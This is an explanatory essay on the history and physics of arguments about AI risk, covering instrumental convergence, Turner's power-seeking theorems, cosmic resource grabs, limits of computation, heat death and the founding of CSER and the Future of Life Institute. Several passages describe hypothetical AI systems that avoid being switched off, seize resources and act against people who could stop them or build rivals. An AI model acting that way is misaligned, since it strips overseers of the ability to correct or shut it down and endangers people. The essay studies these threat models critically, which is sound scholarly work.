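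People often stop acquiring things when getting more is not worth the effort. Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation suggests that a machine would rarely reach that point, because launching probes to other galaxies would use only about one part in seven trillion of the energy the Sun has left to give. Suppose the machine's goal is to prove one theorem, and a second galaxy full of computers would make it only very slightly more certain that the proof is right. Even that gain could justify launching the probes. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would always have a reason to acquire more.

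A machine could still stop because of the goal itself, for example if the goal concerned only the Earth or gave less value to later results. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.5 million light years away, so a machine that valued results 1% less for every year of waiting would have practically no reason to go there. It might still want the nearest stars, which its probes could reach within a decade or so. The argument for taking the whole endowment therefore requires a machine that is extremely patient and also wants as many resources as it can get.

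*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that people have drawn too much from the instrumental convergence thesis. Power may help with most goals, but agents usually have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others for one. Thorstad would find more money useful but would not rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. The case for catastrophe depends on a stronger claim, that many agents would seek power even if it meant permanently disempowering humanity. The cosmic endowment gives agents more uses for power but doesn't affect what else they care about.

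In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to give the thesis a mathematical basis. In a simplified example, a machine can end up in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off. If each state is equally likely to carry the highest reward, staying on is the better choice nine times out of ten. Their theorems generalise this by showing that most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favour actions that keep more options open. The researchers also conjectured, but did not prove, that machines that give enough weight to rewards in the distant future would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

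Thorstad replies by replacing the single "off" state with many harmless states that the machine can never leave, in which it does something like counting sheep. With 90 such states and nine others, the same counting implies that the machine will choose one of the harmless states about 91% of the time. Either this is right and designers have an easy way to make machines safe, or a sensible machine would treat all 90 states as much the same, in which case we can't learn much about what machines will want by counting states. This is a good objection to the theorems as proof that power-seeking is common, but it doesn't show that power-seeking is rare.

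The objection to less formal arguments is weaker. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused, giving moral reasons. This is evidence that current systems can recognise a disastrous reading of an instruction, but much weaker evidence of what a system will do over months of work on its own, because an agent can know a moral objection without acting on it. A disaster requires only that one system with dangerous goals gets far enough ahead of everyone else, whether or not most possible goals are dangerous.

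### The advantage of going first

Bostrom called a world with a single top-level decision-maker a singleton. It can solve its internal coordination problems and prevent threats to its supremacy. He asked how capable a singleton would have to be to take much of the accessible universe, if it was patient and careful about existential risks. *Superintelligence 8*, from the reading group that Grace ran on the book in 2014, reports his answer that human intelligence is already enough. On this view, humanity's main handicap is that it is divided and careless, and it doesn't need superintelligence to reach the stars. Superintelligence could, however, let one party overcome all the others first.

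This is the most disputed part of the argument. Hanson doubted that a single project would outpace the world, and Brundage quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suspected that AI research might run into a wall of exponentially growing complexity. Bengio thought this could explain why whales and elephants, which have bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent. Bostrom had compared a superintelligence's advantage over people to a person's advantage over a mouse, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant's. The probe calculations cannot settle this dispute, because they assume someone has already won the contest on Earth.

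Probes help to explain why a victory might be permanent. When people settled the Earth, their languages and customs changed over thousands of generations. With direct launches, there might be only two steps between the original civilisation and its most distant colony. Probes can also compare copies of their instructions and correct errors. Armstrong and Sandberg concluded that one civilisation could keep its aims much the same across all its colonies.

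Going first also has a defensive purpose. If a group of rebels leaves fast enough, the expansion of the universe can put them out of reach before anyone works out where they went. A ruling power that fears this has a reason to put "police probes" everywhere in advance, even if it has no use for the galaxies. Two civilisations might each take the universe out of fear of the other, even if both would be happy to leave it empty.

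Bostrom and colleagues drew a similar conclusion for politics on Earth. They wrote that if the first superintelligence has a decisive advantage, the future "could end up being wholly determined by this first-mover". They also thought a singleton might be useful if countries could not agree to control some doomsday technology, since somebody might need the power to impose controls.

For most human purposes, a prize this big should make racing for it less attractive, because there is so much to share. Divided equally, 4.1 billion galaxies would give everyone alive today half a galaxy, or about 25 billion stars. Bostrom and colleagues observed that most people would rather have certain control over their own life than a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives. Someone with that preference has nothing to gain by giving up a guaranteed share for a chance at the whole universe. A race makes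 more sense to a person who always wants more, or who thinks the other side would use its share for something terrible.

### Would competition waste the prize?

Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, a paper from the late 1990s, imagines a future with no winner, in which many groups of colonists compete for unclaimed stars. Those who use everything they find to get to the next star fastest will reach most of the new ones, and their habits will spread with them. Colonists who save something to enjoy will fall behind. In the end, the colonists best at moving on hold the frontier, and the stars behind it are largely used up. If this is right, it matters less who starts first or what they value.

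Armstrong and Sandberg noted that Hanson's argument assumes short hops and many generations of colonies. If probes travel directly to every galaxy, there are few generations and much less opportunity for evolution.

In a different reply in 2012, Shulman imagined two civilisations that set out at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with happy lives, while the Locusts only want to spread. Every probe already has to carry designs, maps and an AI, so adding an instruction to create happy lives might increase its data by only one part in a billion. Shulman guessed that this would slow the journey by a trillionth, so the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind after the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years. The Eudaimonians can use resources just as ruthlessly along the way, and start creating happy lives once the most distant galaxies are claimed.

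Shulman's reply depends on the event horizon. If the supply of unclaimed galaxies were endless, even a disadvantage of one part in a trillion would eventually let the Locusts surround their rivals and take nearly everything. In a finite region, chance differences such as the distances between stars matter more. The argument would therefore lose much of its force if dark energy faded away. It also assumes that colonists can defend what they have taken without using all their resources on weapons.

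Hanson accepted the logic but thought the strategy would require a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find it in a person. But the same method works for bad goals. A patient paperclip machine could wait just as well as the Eudaimonians, so weak selection among the colonists makes the goals of whoever sets out matter more.

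### What it would take to threaten people here

A machine could be dangerous without acting on this scale. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. Factories and computers that gave off another tenth of that as heat would warm the planet by at least 6°C, while using only about one part in 30 billion of the Sun's output. An AI that owned them would not have to be patient or interested in other stars. It would not have to be a singleton either, because several competing AIs could do this together. The danger would require only that their goals conflicted with what people need and that people could no longer stop them.

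Yudkowsky and Soares put a cosmic ending in their 2025 book. On the book's website, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* explains that the chapter is partly meant to convey what is at stake, and that it doesn't matter how close a superintelligence gets to the physical limits.

A superintelligence that cared about people even slightly might well spare them, because in so large a universe it would give up very little by doing so. The Earth gets so little of the Sun's light that a machine could leave us ours and still have almost all of it. Bostrom and colleagues made a similar point about an extremely rich state, which could give everyone in the world an excellent life for 0.1% of its income, so the important thing is that it gives something. But a machine that didn't care about people at all would have no reason to give up even a tiny share, and it might have a reason to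 act against people who could switch it off or build a rival. A rival could compete for the same galaxies, so the more galaxies there are within reach, the more reason a machine that wants them has to make sure that people never build one.

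## Limits of computation and the heat death of the universe

How much a machine could do with all those galaxies depends on how fast matter can compute and how long usable energy lasts. Some people on the Extropians list doubted that a superintelligence would face any limits. In October 1997 Yudkowsky, who was 18, challenged list members to name a physical constraint on future superintelligences, or "the Powers", that he could not get around. Sandberg asked him to stick to known physics, because otherwise he could win by appealing to "angels sent by the Omega Point". Yudkowsky replied that general relativity might permit loops in time, and therefore infinitely fast computers, and he put the burden of proof on anyone who believed in limits. Two years later, after reading a news story, Yudkowsky (1999), in *TECH*, proposed folding planet-sized computers into tiny pockets of space.

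Sandberg's rule was the more useful one, because other people can check a limit that follows from known physics.

### The one-kilogram computer

The best-known limit comes from *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, which the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd published in *Nature* in August 2000. Lloyd imagined a computer that weighs one kilogram, fills one litre and works as fast as physics allows.

To compute anything, a machine has to change from one state to another that is clearly different. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ ÷ 2E seconds to do this, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, so it can make at most 2E ÷ πħ changes per second. By Einstein's formula, a kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. If all that energy went into computing, the machine could perform up to 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the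 energy among more processors would not raise the total, because each would run more slowly.

The same machine could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits, but only by turning all its matter into radiation at nearly 600 million kelvin. Lloyd compared it to "a thermonuclear explosion or a little piece of the Big Bang". Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, clearing the errors would give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun emits.

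Lloyd also considered a computer that stays in one piece. A kilogram of ordinary matter has about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each nucleus held one bit and changed 10¹⁵ times a second, the computer would perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second. He did not guarantee that anyone would ever reach either limit.

These figures do show that human brains are far below the maximum. In his work on the advantages of digital minds, Kaj Sotala cites Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate that a detailed copy of a brain would most likely need between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ arithmetic operations per second. Even at the top of that range, Lloyd's ordinary-matter computer could run 10¹⁵ brains. Since one arithmetic operation may take thousands of bit changes, 10¹¹ or 10¹² brains might be more realistic, which is still far more than the number of people alive today.

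The brain does better in a comparison of energy use. It runs on about 20 watts, enough for 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second at body temperature and the Landauer limit. A copy that performed 10²⁵ operations per second and erased one bit each time would need at least 30 kilowatts, 1,500 times as much as the original. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, argued that the brain's energy needs are a poor basis for judging whether AI is practical, because an AI doesn't have to imitate billions of neurons firing. It could work directly with higher-level representations, and might need far less computation.

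A physical limit also doesn't show how close any particular machine will get to it. Lloyd's formula depends on a computer's energy and not its design, so a kilogram of sand has the same limit as a kilogram of the best chips. He calculated that computers would take about 250 years to reach the limit if they kept improving at the usual rate, which he considered highly unlikely.

Dai (2000), in *NewScientist article on the ultimate laptop*, posted the abstract of Lloyd's paper to the Extropians list three days after the paper appeared in *Nature*. The next day another member, John Clark (2000), posted its closing sentences, including Lloyd's doubts about the 250-year figure.

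In the debate over an intelligence explosion, the physical limit on computation implies only that growth must eventually stop. A laptop in 2000 performed about 10¹⁰ operations per second, so speeds could double another hundred times before reaching the limit for ordinary matter. AI could become extremely dangerous after a small fraction of those doublings, or progress could stall after five.

More operations don't always mean much more ability, either. Suppose a machine must try every combination of yes-or-no choices to find the best plan. Each extra choice doubles the work, so a computer 10³⁰ times as fast can handle only about a hundred more choices. A better method might help far more than a faster machine, and Lloyd's limits don't apply to finding better methods.

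### Brains the size of planets

The year before, Sandberg (1999) had studied much larger computers in *The physics of information processing superobjects*. Hanson (1999) announced the paper on the Extropians list in *New Article at Journal of Transhumanism* and included an abstract that lists limits on density, speed, size, heat and communication. The paper's subtitle, "Daily Life Among the Jupiter Brains", refers to the planet-sized computers that list members had been discussing for years.

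One of Sandberg's designs, Zeus, is a ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres, somewhat larger than Earth's. Fusion reactors outside the ball supply its power, and radiators on a surrounding shield get rid of the heat. Nearly all the processors and memory are in an outer layer only 1.35 kilometres thick. Optical links between them fill the remaining 99.9% of the volume.

Even with all those links, messages between the parts of such a machine would be slow relative to its processing speed. Sandberg's later blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives the average time for light to travel between two random points in a sphere of radius R as 36R ÷ 35c, where c is the speed of light. For Zeus this is about 31 thousandths of a second. Signals in a human brain can take longer, but neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, so even a delay of a tenth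 of a second lasts only ten firings. A processor in Zeus running at a billion steps a second would complete 31 million steps during the average delay. At a hundred steps a second, the same number of steps would take about three and a half days.

A computer like this would be good at work that divides into many separate parts, but a small machine would be better for a single chain of thought. Lloyd found the same trade-off when he considered an extreme case, a one-kilogram computer compressed into a black hole. It would be no faster in total than an uncompressed one and would have far less memory, about 10¹⁶ bits, but a signal could cross it in roughly the time one bit takes to change. A planet-sized computer might therefore behave less like a single mind than like a civilisation whose members communicate slowly. This is a reason to doubt that intelligence simply grows with size, but it does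 little to ease worries about AI, since a dangerous machine could be small.

### A finite amount of thinking

Dyson had hoped that life could think forever on a finite store of energy by slowing down and hibernating. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), replied that this cannot work if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. Such a universe has a minimum temperature, as Ćirković also noted, because it is full of faint radiation that never cools below about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, so any radiator will eventually settle at that temperature.

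On Dyson's assumptions, the energy needed for one moment of human consciousness is proportional to temperature. A one-second moment takes about 200 joules at 300 kelvin, but would take less than 2 × 10⁻³⁰ joules at the minimum temperature, so one joule could in principle sustain 2 × 10²² years of human experience. Because the energy needed can't fall any further, a finite store of energy can support only a finite amount of thought.

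Krauss and Starkman thought that eternal life was impossible even if the universe's expansion were not accelerating. They argued that a civilisation in an expanding universe could gather only a finite amount of energy. They also argued that a hibernating society would need an alarm clock, which would use power and eventually break with nobody awake to repair it. Finally, a mind with a finite memory has to erase old thoughts to make room for new ones. If it stopped erasing, it could only reshuffle the same data, which they did not count as life.

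Dyson answered that analogue computers, which store information in continuously varying quantities, could avoid the problem. The philosopher Clément Vidal writes in *The Beginning and the End* (2013) that this saves the core of Dyson's argument unless the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. The dispute would therefore matter again only if dark energy fades away. For the universe as most cosmologists describe it, Krauss and Starkman were right that only a finite amount of computation is possible.

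They also estimated that beings with metabolisms like ours could in principle last for more than 10⁵⁰ years, and said that the ultimate limits might be of more philosophical than practical interest.

### Waiting for the universe to cool

A civilisation with a finite supply of energy might want to save it until it can be used for the most computation. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) proposed that this is why we see no aliens. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the word for sleeping through a hot summer.

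Erasing a bit takes less energy in colder surroundings. The expansion of the universe will cool the sky to its minimum temperature in about 1.4 trillion years, when a joule will erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. Computers can avoid most erasures by computing in reversible steps, but they still have to erase bits to correct errors. A civilisation that wanted as much computation as possible would therefore claim galaxies early and then stay dormant until the sky had cooled.

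The effect is so large that the Earth alone, converted entirely to energy in the far future, would outdo the observable universe today:

| | Energy available | Temperature of the sky | Bits erased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burn the observable universe now | 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ joules | 2.73 kelvin | 2 × 10⁹² |
| Burn the Earth in the far future | 5.3 × 10⁴¹ joules | 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin | 2 × 10⁹⁴ |

This is hard to reconcile with the urgency of Ćirković's earlier paper, in which he counted the lives lost with every century of unused starlight. A typical star turns only about 0.07% of its mass into light over its lifetime. A civilisation that could later convert the rest into energy would lose little by waiting, and using the starlight early would be inefficient anyway. The only remaining reason to hurry would be to reach other galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them away. Even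 that is less important than it seems, because Sandberg and colleagues calculated that one supercluster used late is worth far more than the whole reachable universe used early.

They also wrote that the larger stakes strengthen Bostrom's case for reducing risk first. That is true when reducing risk competes with other good causes. In the choice between speed and safety, larger stakes raise the value of both in the same proportion, so they don't favor either. But waiting loses less if nobody wants to use the energy for another trillion years.

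The full gain of 10³⁰ would be very hard to get, because cold objects radiate heat so slowly. At the lowest temperatures, a civilisation the size of a supercluster would have to wait about 10¹⁷ years after each erasure. At that rate, erasing the Earth's 2 × 10⁹⁴ bits would take about 10¹¹¹ years. Matter may not last that long, since some theories predict that protons decay. Sandberg and colleagues also worked out less extreme cases:

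| What sets the working temperature | Temperature | Gain over computing today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The coldest the sky will ever get | 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin | 10³⁰ |
| The point where quantum effects cause more errors than heat | 10⁻⁸ kelvin | 270 million |
| Finishing within 10³³ years, in case protons decay | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ kelvin | 360,000 |

Even the smallest of these gains would justify a long sleep, if the reasoning about temperature were right. But at 10⁻⁸ kelvin the Earth would no longer come anywhere near the observable universe.

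The hypothesis cannot explain the silent sky if even one civilisation is impatient, a weakness it shares with explanations based on peaceful aliens or unambitious machines. Sandberg and colleagues suggested that sleeping civilisations would leave automatic guards to stop younger ones from launching probes. They treated each civilisation as a singleton, or something close to one. They also noted that some sleepers would want to stop galaxies from colliding and scattering matter. Moving a galaxy out of the way in a billion years would take an engine as bright as 500 trillion suns. Since astronomers see no such engines, any sleepers nearby must care little about that loss.

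### Why aliens need not sleep

Charles Bennett of IBM, who had shown in 1973 that computers can work reversibly, thought the physics of the aestivation hypothesis was wrong, as did Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel. In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), they argued that the scarce resource is negentropy, and that one bit of it erases one bit of error at any temperature. For example, a computer with a million blank bits of memory can clear a million errors by swapping them into the blank space, whether the sky is warm or cold.

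Temperature matters if the computer has to release its entropy into the sky, because removing the same amount of entropy means releasing more heat when the sky is warmer. Sandberg and colleagues in effect assumed that the computer had no other option. That would be true if the only resource available were something like a raised weight, which stores energy but can't absorb entropy. But the universe today is full of objects at different temperatures, which can absorb a great deal of entropy.

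Two metal blocks are enough to show the mistake. Suppose that both are perfectly insulated, that each takes 1,000 joules to warm by one kelvin, and that one is at 100 kelvin and the other at 300. A perfect engine running between them can clear errors from a computer's memory and put the entropy into the blocks until both reach 200 kelvin. The blocks have room for

1,000 × ln[200² ÷ (100 × 300)] = 288 joules per kelvin

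of extra entropy. Dividing by k ln 2, or 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴, gives 3 × 10²⁵ bits. The temperature of the sky does not appear in the calculation.

The blocks still contain all the heat they started with, so their owner can save it for a colder age. There are three plans to compare:

| Plan | Bits erased now | Bits erased in the far future |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run engines against today's sky, and keep doing so as it cools | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | Almost none |
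| Leave the blocks alone until the sky is coldest | None | 1.6 × 10⁵⁸ |
| Even out the blocks now and save their heat | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁵⁸ |

The last two plans erase exactly the same number of bits in total. Sleepers would erase an extra 3 × 10²⁵ bits later, too few to show in the table, but the others have already erased exactly that many. Hanson's blog post *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* describes this as having no "penalty for early withdrawal".

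Sandberg and colleagues were right that dumping heat into a warm sky, as the first plan does, is enormously wasteful, but they wrongly treated this waste as unavoidable in all computation. In the block model, waiting for a cold sky is still worthwhile once the blocks are at the same temperature, as Bennett and colleagues agreed. But they argued that a civilisation could delay the wait by building an insulated box, trapping some of the present sky's radiation inside it and using the box as another cold block. It would have to wait only after running out of matter for boxes.

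Sandberg and colleagues had noticed that a supply of order other than energy could be used to erase information. They presumed that making one would take work "unless it can be found naturally untapped". The critics reply that the universe is still full of untapped supplies. Sandberg confirmed that the critics had summarised his argument fairly, and he and his two co-authors helped by email with the model, though they did not endorse it. They do not appear to have published a reply.

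The critics did not claim to have settled how a real civilisation should spend the next trillion years. Their model treats the sky as an endless cold reservoir, but only a finite number of photons are within reach, and they acknowledged that this might undo both sides' arguments. No insulation is perfect either. Still, the rebuttal removes the reason for expecting aliens to be dormant. Hanson added that aliens would have to stay active to watch for attacks. They might run their computers slowly, since this uses less negentropy per step, but they should start at once.

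The rebuttal also restores some of the urgency of Ćirković's original argument. Stars release entropy into a sky that is still warm, which is the wasteful first plan on a huge scale. Bennett and colleagues concluded that the cooling sky gives a civilisation an extra reason to control as much matter as possible, including matter that is cold and useless today, because it could later hold entropy.

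### What heat death added to AI risk

The idea that advanced minds would turn matter into computers is older than these calculations. In his 1992 essay *Pigs in Cyberspace*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a human mind would fit into less than 10¹⁵ bits, and a person with immediate surroundings into 10¹⁸. He estimated that the solar system contains about 10⁵⁶ atoms. If every ten atoms stored one bit, there would be room for 10³⁷ people with their surroundings.

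Taking heat death into account made such totals even larger, but no more reliable. At the lowest possible temperature, the energy in one kilogram of matter could power about 3.5 × 10⁶⁹ bit erasures. That is enough for more than 10⁴² lives, using Bostrom's figure of 10²⁷ operations per life and assuming one erasure per operation. On his 2003 figures, the whole supercluster supports only 10³⁸ lives at a time. Such totals are not much help in deciding what to do this century, because changing the assumed date of use can multiply them by 10³⁰.

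The physics also provides no evidence that a superintelligence would want to compute as much as possible. Sandberg and colleagues relied on the instrumental convergence thesis for that claim, and they took information processing as a good measure of how much value resources could create. If the thesis is true, thermodynamics can help predict how a very patient machine would use its matter. The same physics suggests that a machine with modest goals could achieve them with very little matter. Sandberg and colleagues noted that civilisations with limited aims might be content to stay at home and wait.

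A machine that planned to stay dormant for a trillion years would be no safer for people than one that acted immediately. It would first have to make sure that nobody used up its matter or switched it off while it was dormant. On Bennett and colleagues' account, it would also want matter that it had no immediate use for, and if it took the Earth, the people living here would be no better off if it stored the planet than if it burned it straight away.

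A finite energy budget affects the argument in one way, by giving two very ambitious and patient agents a permanent reason for conflict. In the universe that Dyson hoped for, two civilisations with different goals could each go on forever without needing the other's share. If the universe's accelerating expansion limits the total, one civilisation can never have the energy that the other uses. But this shortage would become pressing only after an extremely long time, far too late to matter in a conflict between a machine and the people around it.

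## Physicists as founders and public advocates, 2012 to 2017

Physicists also influenced the debate about AI outside their technical work. From 2012, several helped to found organisations to study its risks, and their fame brought them to the attention of people unfamiliar with concepts such as light cones and negentropy.

Martin Rees had been warning the public for longer than the others. He is a cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, and his book *Our Final Century* came out in 2003. The New Republic's *Apocalypse Soon*, a 2014 report on the people who study such risks, describes the book as giving mankind a 50/50 chance of surviving to 2100. Rees had written about "our present civilisation", which could collapse without everyone dying. Astronomy gave him a sense of how much time lies ahead. The Sun will last another six billion years, and he expects whatever lives then to differ from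 us as much as we differ from bacteria. He based the 50% estimate on his judgement about technology, not on astronomy, and he worried most about biotechnology.

### From a taxi in Copenhagen to a centre in Cambridge

In the summer of 2011 the philosopher Huw Price, who was about to take up a chair at Cambridge, shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn of Skype. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) recalled that Tallinn thought himself as likely to die in an AI accident as from cancer or heart disease. Price introduced Tallinn to Rees. The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012) reported that the three had started a joint project by June 2012. That November the university announced their plan for a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

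At that point the centre was little more than three names. It had no premises or long-term funding, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, a progress report from the following year. Tallinn paid the initial costs. Hawking joined the advisers, and the centre's first big grant application named Rees, the philosophers Price and Bostrom, and an economist as lead researchers. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* describes the aim as steering some of Cambridge's intellectual resources and scientific reputation towards the problem.

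Rees was the only one of the three who worked as a physicist, and their case for worrying about AI did not depend on physics. The University of Cambridge began its announcement with I. J. Good and the intelligence explosion. Price's argument started from biology. Evolution had to build a brain that fits through a birth canal and runs on about 1,000 calories a day (the brain's 20 watts is closer to 400). Machines would not have these limits, so they may one day do what brains do, but much faster and better. People dominate the Earth because they are good at controlling their surroundings, and they are driving gorillas to extinction without hostility, by arranging the world to suit themselves. A machine even better at this could do the same to people.

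Some critics thought that computers would never write philosophy or appreciate beauty. Price replied that an automated furniture factory would not need to do either to seize resources that people depend on. The reply is good because it avoids arguing about what intelligence is, but it doesn't show how likely the danger is. Price admitted that he had not seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was in the taxi. He recommended the research as a precaution worth taking even if the danger was unlikely.

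Tallinn has a physics degree and, according to the Faraday Institute's *Jaan Tallinn*, wrote his thesis on crossing interstellar distances by warping space-time. But he came to AI risk by reading Yudkowsky, and he mattered to the field mainly as a donor. The New Republic reported that by 2014 he had given a couple of million dollars to eight organisations. He also described the stakes in cosmic terms, telling the magazine that it was fun to be born when "the fate of the universe is at stake", although his fear of dying in an AI accident didn't depend on any stakes beyond Earth.

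### Five founders and a newspaper article

Max Tegmark, the MIT cosmologist who had worked with Bostrom on doomsday catastrophes, co-founded the Future of Life Institute in the Boston area. The institute's *Our history* dates its founding and its launch event at MIT to May 2014. Tallinn co-founded this institute too. *The Future of AI* (2015), also from the institute, describes the other founders as Anthony Aguirre, a theoretical cosmologist; Meia Chita-Tegmark, who did research in developmental psychology; and Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics. Krakovna came to the subject through the rationality community, the circle of readers around Yudkowsky's writing, rather than through physics. In the institute's *Victoria Krakovna*, she explains that this community convinced her that AI safety and the long-term future were important.

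A few weeks before the launch, Tegmark published a short article with Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and Frank Wilczek, who had helped review the risks of the Brookhaven collider. The Huffington Post ran it in April, and The Independent printed it on 1 May as *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014). The title refers to a Johnny Depp film then in cinemas.

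Three of the four were physicists, but only one sentence of their argument is about physics. They wrote that no physical law prevents particles from being organised to compute better than human brains do. That is true, and it rebuts the claim that superintelligence is impossible in principle. It doesn't help predict when superintelligence will arrive, because no physical law rules out the planet-sized computers discussed on the Extropians list either.

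The rest of the argument concerned Good's intelligence explosion, after which a machine might outwit financial markets and political leaders or develop weapons that people cannot understand. The four wrote that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can. They complained that hardly anyone was doing serious research on this outside a few non-profit institutes, and they named CSER, Bostrom's institute, Yudkowsky's institute and the Future of Life Institute.

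Their article was partly an appeal for their own organisations. As Marie-France Moss (2014) noted on the website of Cambridge's philosophy faculty, Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on CSER's advisory board, and Tegmark had just founded another of the four institutes. These ties don't make them wrong about the lack of research.

### If aliens wrote ahead

People remember the article mainly for comparing AI to a visit from powerful aliens. Hawking and his colleagues doubted that people would just reply "OK, call us when you get here" if such aliens wrote to say they would arrive in a few decades, but thought that people were treating AI in much this way.

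The comparison is effective against the excuse that superintelligence is too far away to think about, because hardly anyone would consider thirty years too much time to prepare for such visitors. It is also accurate about power, since the intentions of much stronger visitors would matter more than ours once they arrived, so any useful preparation would have to happen before then.

But the comparison omits the best reason to think that safety research could succeed. People can choose whether to build an AI and what to train it to do, and they can study weaker versions first. Safety research depends on these advantages, and none of them applies to the aliens in the story, who already exist, formed their character long before they wrote to us, and are coming whatever we do. The aliens' announcement also makes the arrival date of AI seem too certain. According to Pressenza, most of the AI researchers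 at a conference the following January guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060, while some experts still thought it was centuries away. Still, even a 50% chance of such a visit would justify a good deal of preparation.

The comparison is too comforting in another way. No company would make money by bringing the aliens here sooner, and a threat from space might well unite people. AI companies, by contrast, compete to build the most capable system, which gives each a reason to take less care than it would without rivals.

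In 2010 Hawking warned that a more advanced alien civilisation would probably destroy us, citing human history as evidence of how intelligent life can turn out. In December 2014 he told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The astrophysicist Mario Livio (2015) wrote in *Intelligent Machines* that the two warnings together, if taken seriously, could imply that we should neither search for advanced civilisations nor try to build superior machines.

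The first conclusion doesn't follow, because only sending signals, not listening for them, might reveal where we are. AI has no harmless counterpart to listening, since building the machine creates the danger. Livio's second conclusion is therefore more reasonable, although in the 2014 article Hawking had asked for research on avoiding the risks, not for a halt.

The two warnings also need different evidence. Aliens that evolved by competing for food and territory might resemble human conquerors, so human history is at least weak evidence about them. Machines did not evolve this way, so the case for fearing them rests on Omohundro's point that more resources help with almost any goal, and on the difficulty of giving a machine the right goal. A reader can therefore dismiss Hawking's argument about aliens and still accept the argument about machines.

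### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute held its first conference at a resort in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organisers admitted no journalists and agreed not to share anyone's remarks without permission. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists 11 people on the scientific organising committee. Nine came from AI research or AI companies, including the three founders of DeepMind. The other two were Tegmark and an economist.

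Participants discussed jobs, law and how soon human-level AI might arrive. The programme had no session on cosmology, and none of its 17 speakers was a working physicist. One session was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?". Its speakers were Bostrom, Tallinn, the computer scientist Bart Selman and Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, and its panel included Yudkowsky and Vinge. Hanson took part in the session on economics. People who had argued with each other on the Extropians list in the 1990s attended alongside the founders of DeepMind.

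Tallinn paid for the meeting. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) reports 79 participants. The institute spent 5% of its $2.9 million budget on conferences in 2015, mostly on this one, so the meeting probably cost less than $150,000. The participants helped draft a list of research priorities. An open letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and by the end of the year more than 8,600 people had signed it. Signers included the founders of DeepMind and leaders of AI research at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft.

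On 15 January Musk gave the institute $10 million for research. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Musk did not mention the views of physicists or the number of stars. If he meant what he said, Tegmark and Aguirre contributed as hosts, by helping bring together people whose opinions counted in AI and whose signatures then helped bring in the money.

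Musk was probably convinced of the risk before the letter, since he had publicly praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the previous summer and had just spoken at the conference. The letter may have given him a good occasion to act. Yudkowsky's institute and Bostrom's had existed for years without attracting anything like this support from AI researchers, which is some evidence that a well-connected professor at MIT made a difference. The timing also helped, since Google had bought DeepMind a year earlier and AI was improving quickly. Anyone who had tried the same thing in 2008 would have had a much harder time.

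### What Musk's money paid for

Nearly 300 applicants asked for $105 million in total. On 1 July 2015 the institute announced 37 grants. The awards in its annual report add up to $6.7 million, although the same report gives a total of $7.1 million and a later page gives $6.5 million. Grouped by subject, they were:

| Subject | Grants | Total | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable, secure or understandable systems | 15 | $2.17 million | Detecting when a system faces something its designers did not expect |
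| Human values, ethical rules and oversight | 9 | $1.66 million | Russell's work on "value alignment" |
| A policy research centre | 1 | $1.50 million | Bostrom's institute, with CSER |
| Law, economics, weapons and forecasting | 8 | $0.92 million | Keeping autonomous weapons under human control |
| Meetings and courses | 4 | $0.45 million | A summit on AI and the future of work |

None of the titles mentions cosmology, and only two mention superintelligence. Most of the work would have been useful to someone who cared only about self-driving cars and bank software. The largest award went to Bostrom, one of the people who had developed the cosmic arguments, but it was for research on AI policy.

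One project did borrow from the history of physics. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute planned to study simplified models of AI systems that let people correct their goals. Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* includes its justification, which compares the work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's. In 1903 Tsiolkovsky derived the equation for how much fuel a rocket needs, long before anyone could reach space. (Armstrong and Sandberg's formula for interstellar probes is the same equation adjusted for speeds close to that of light.)

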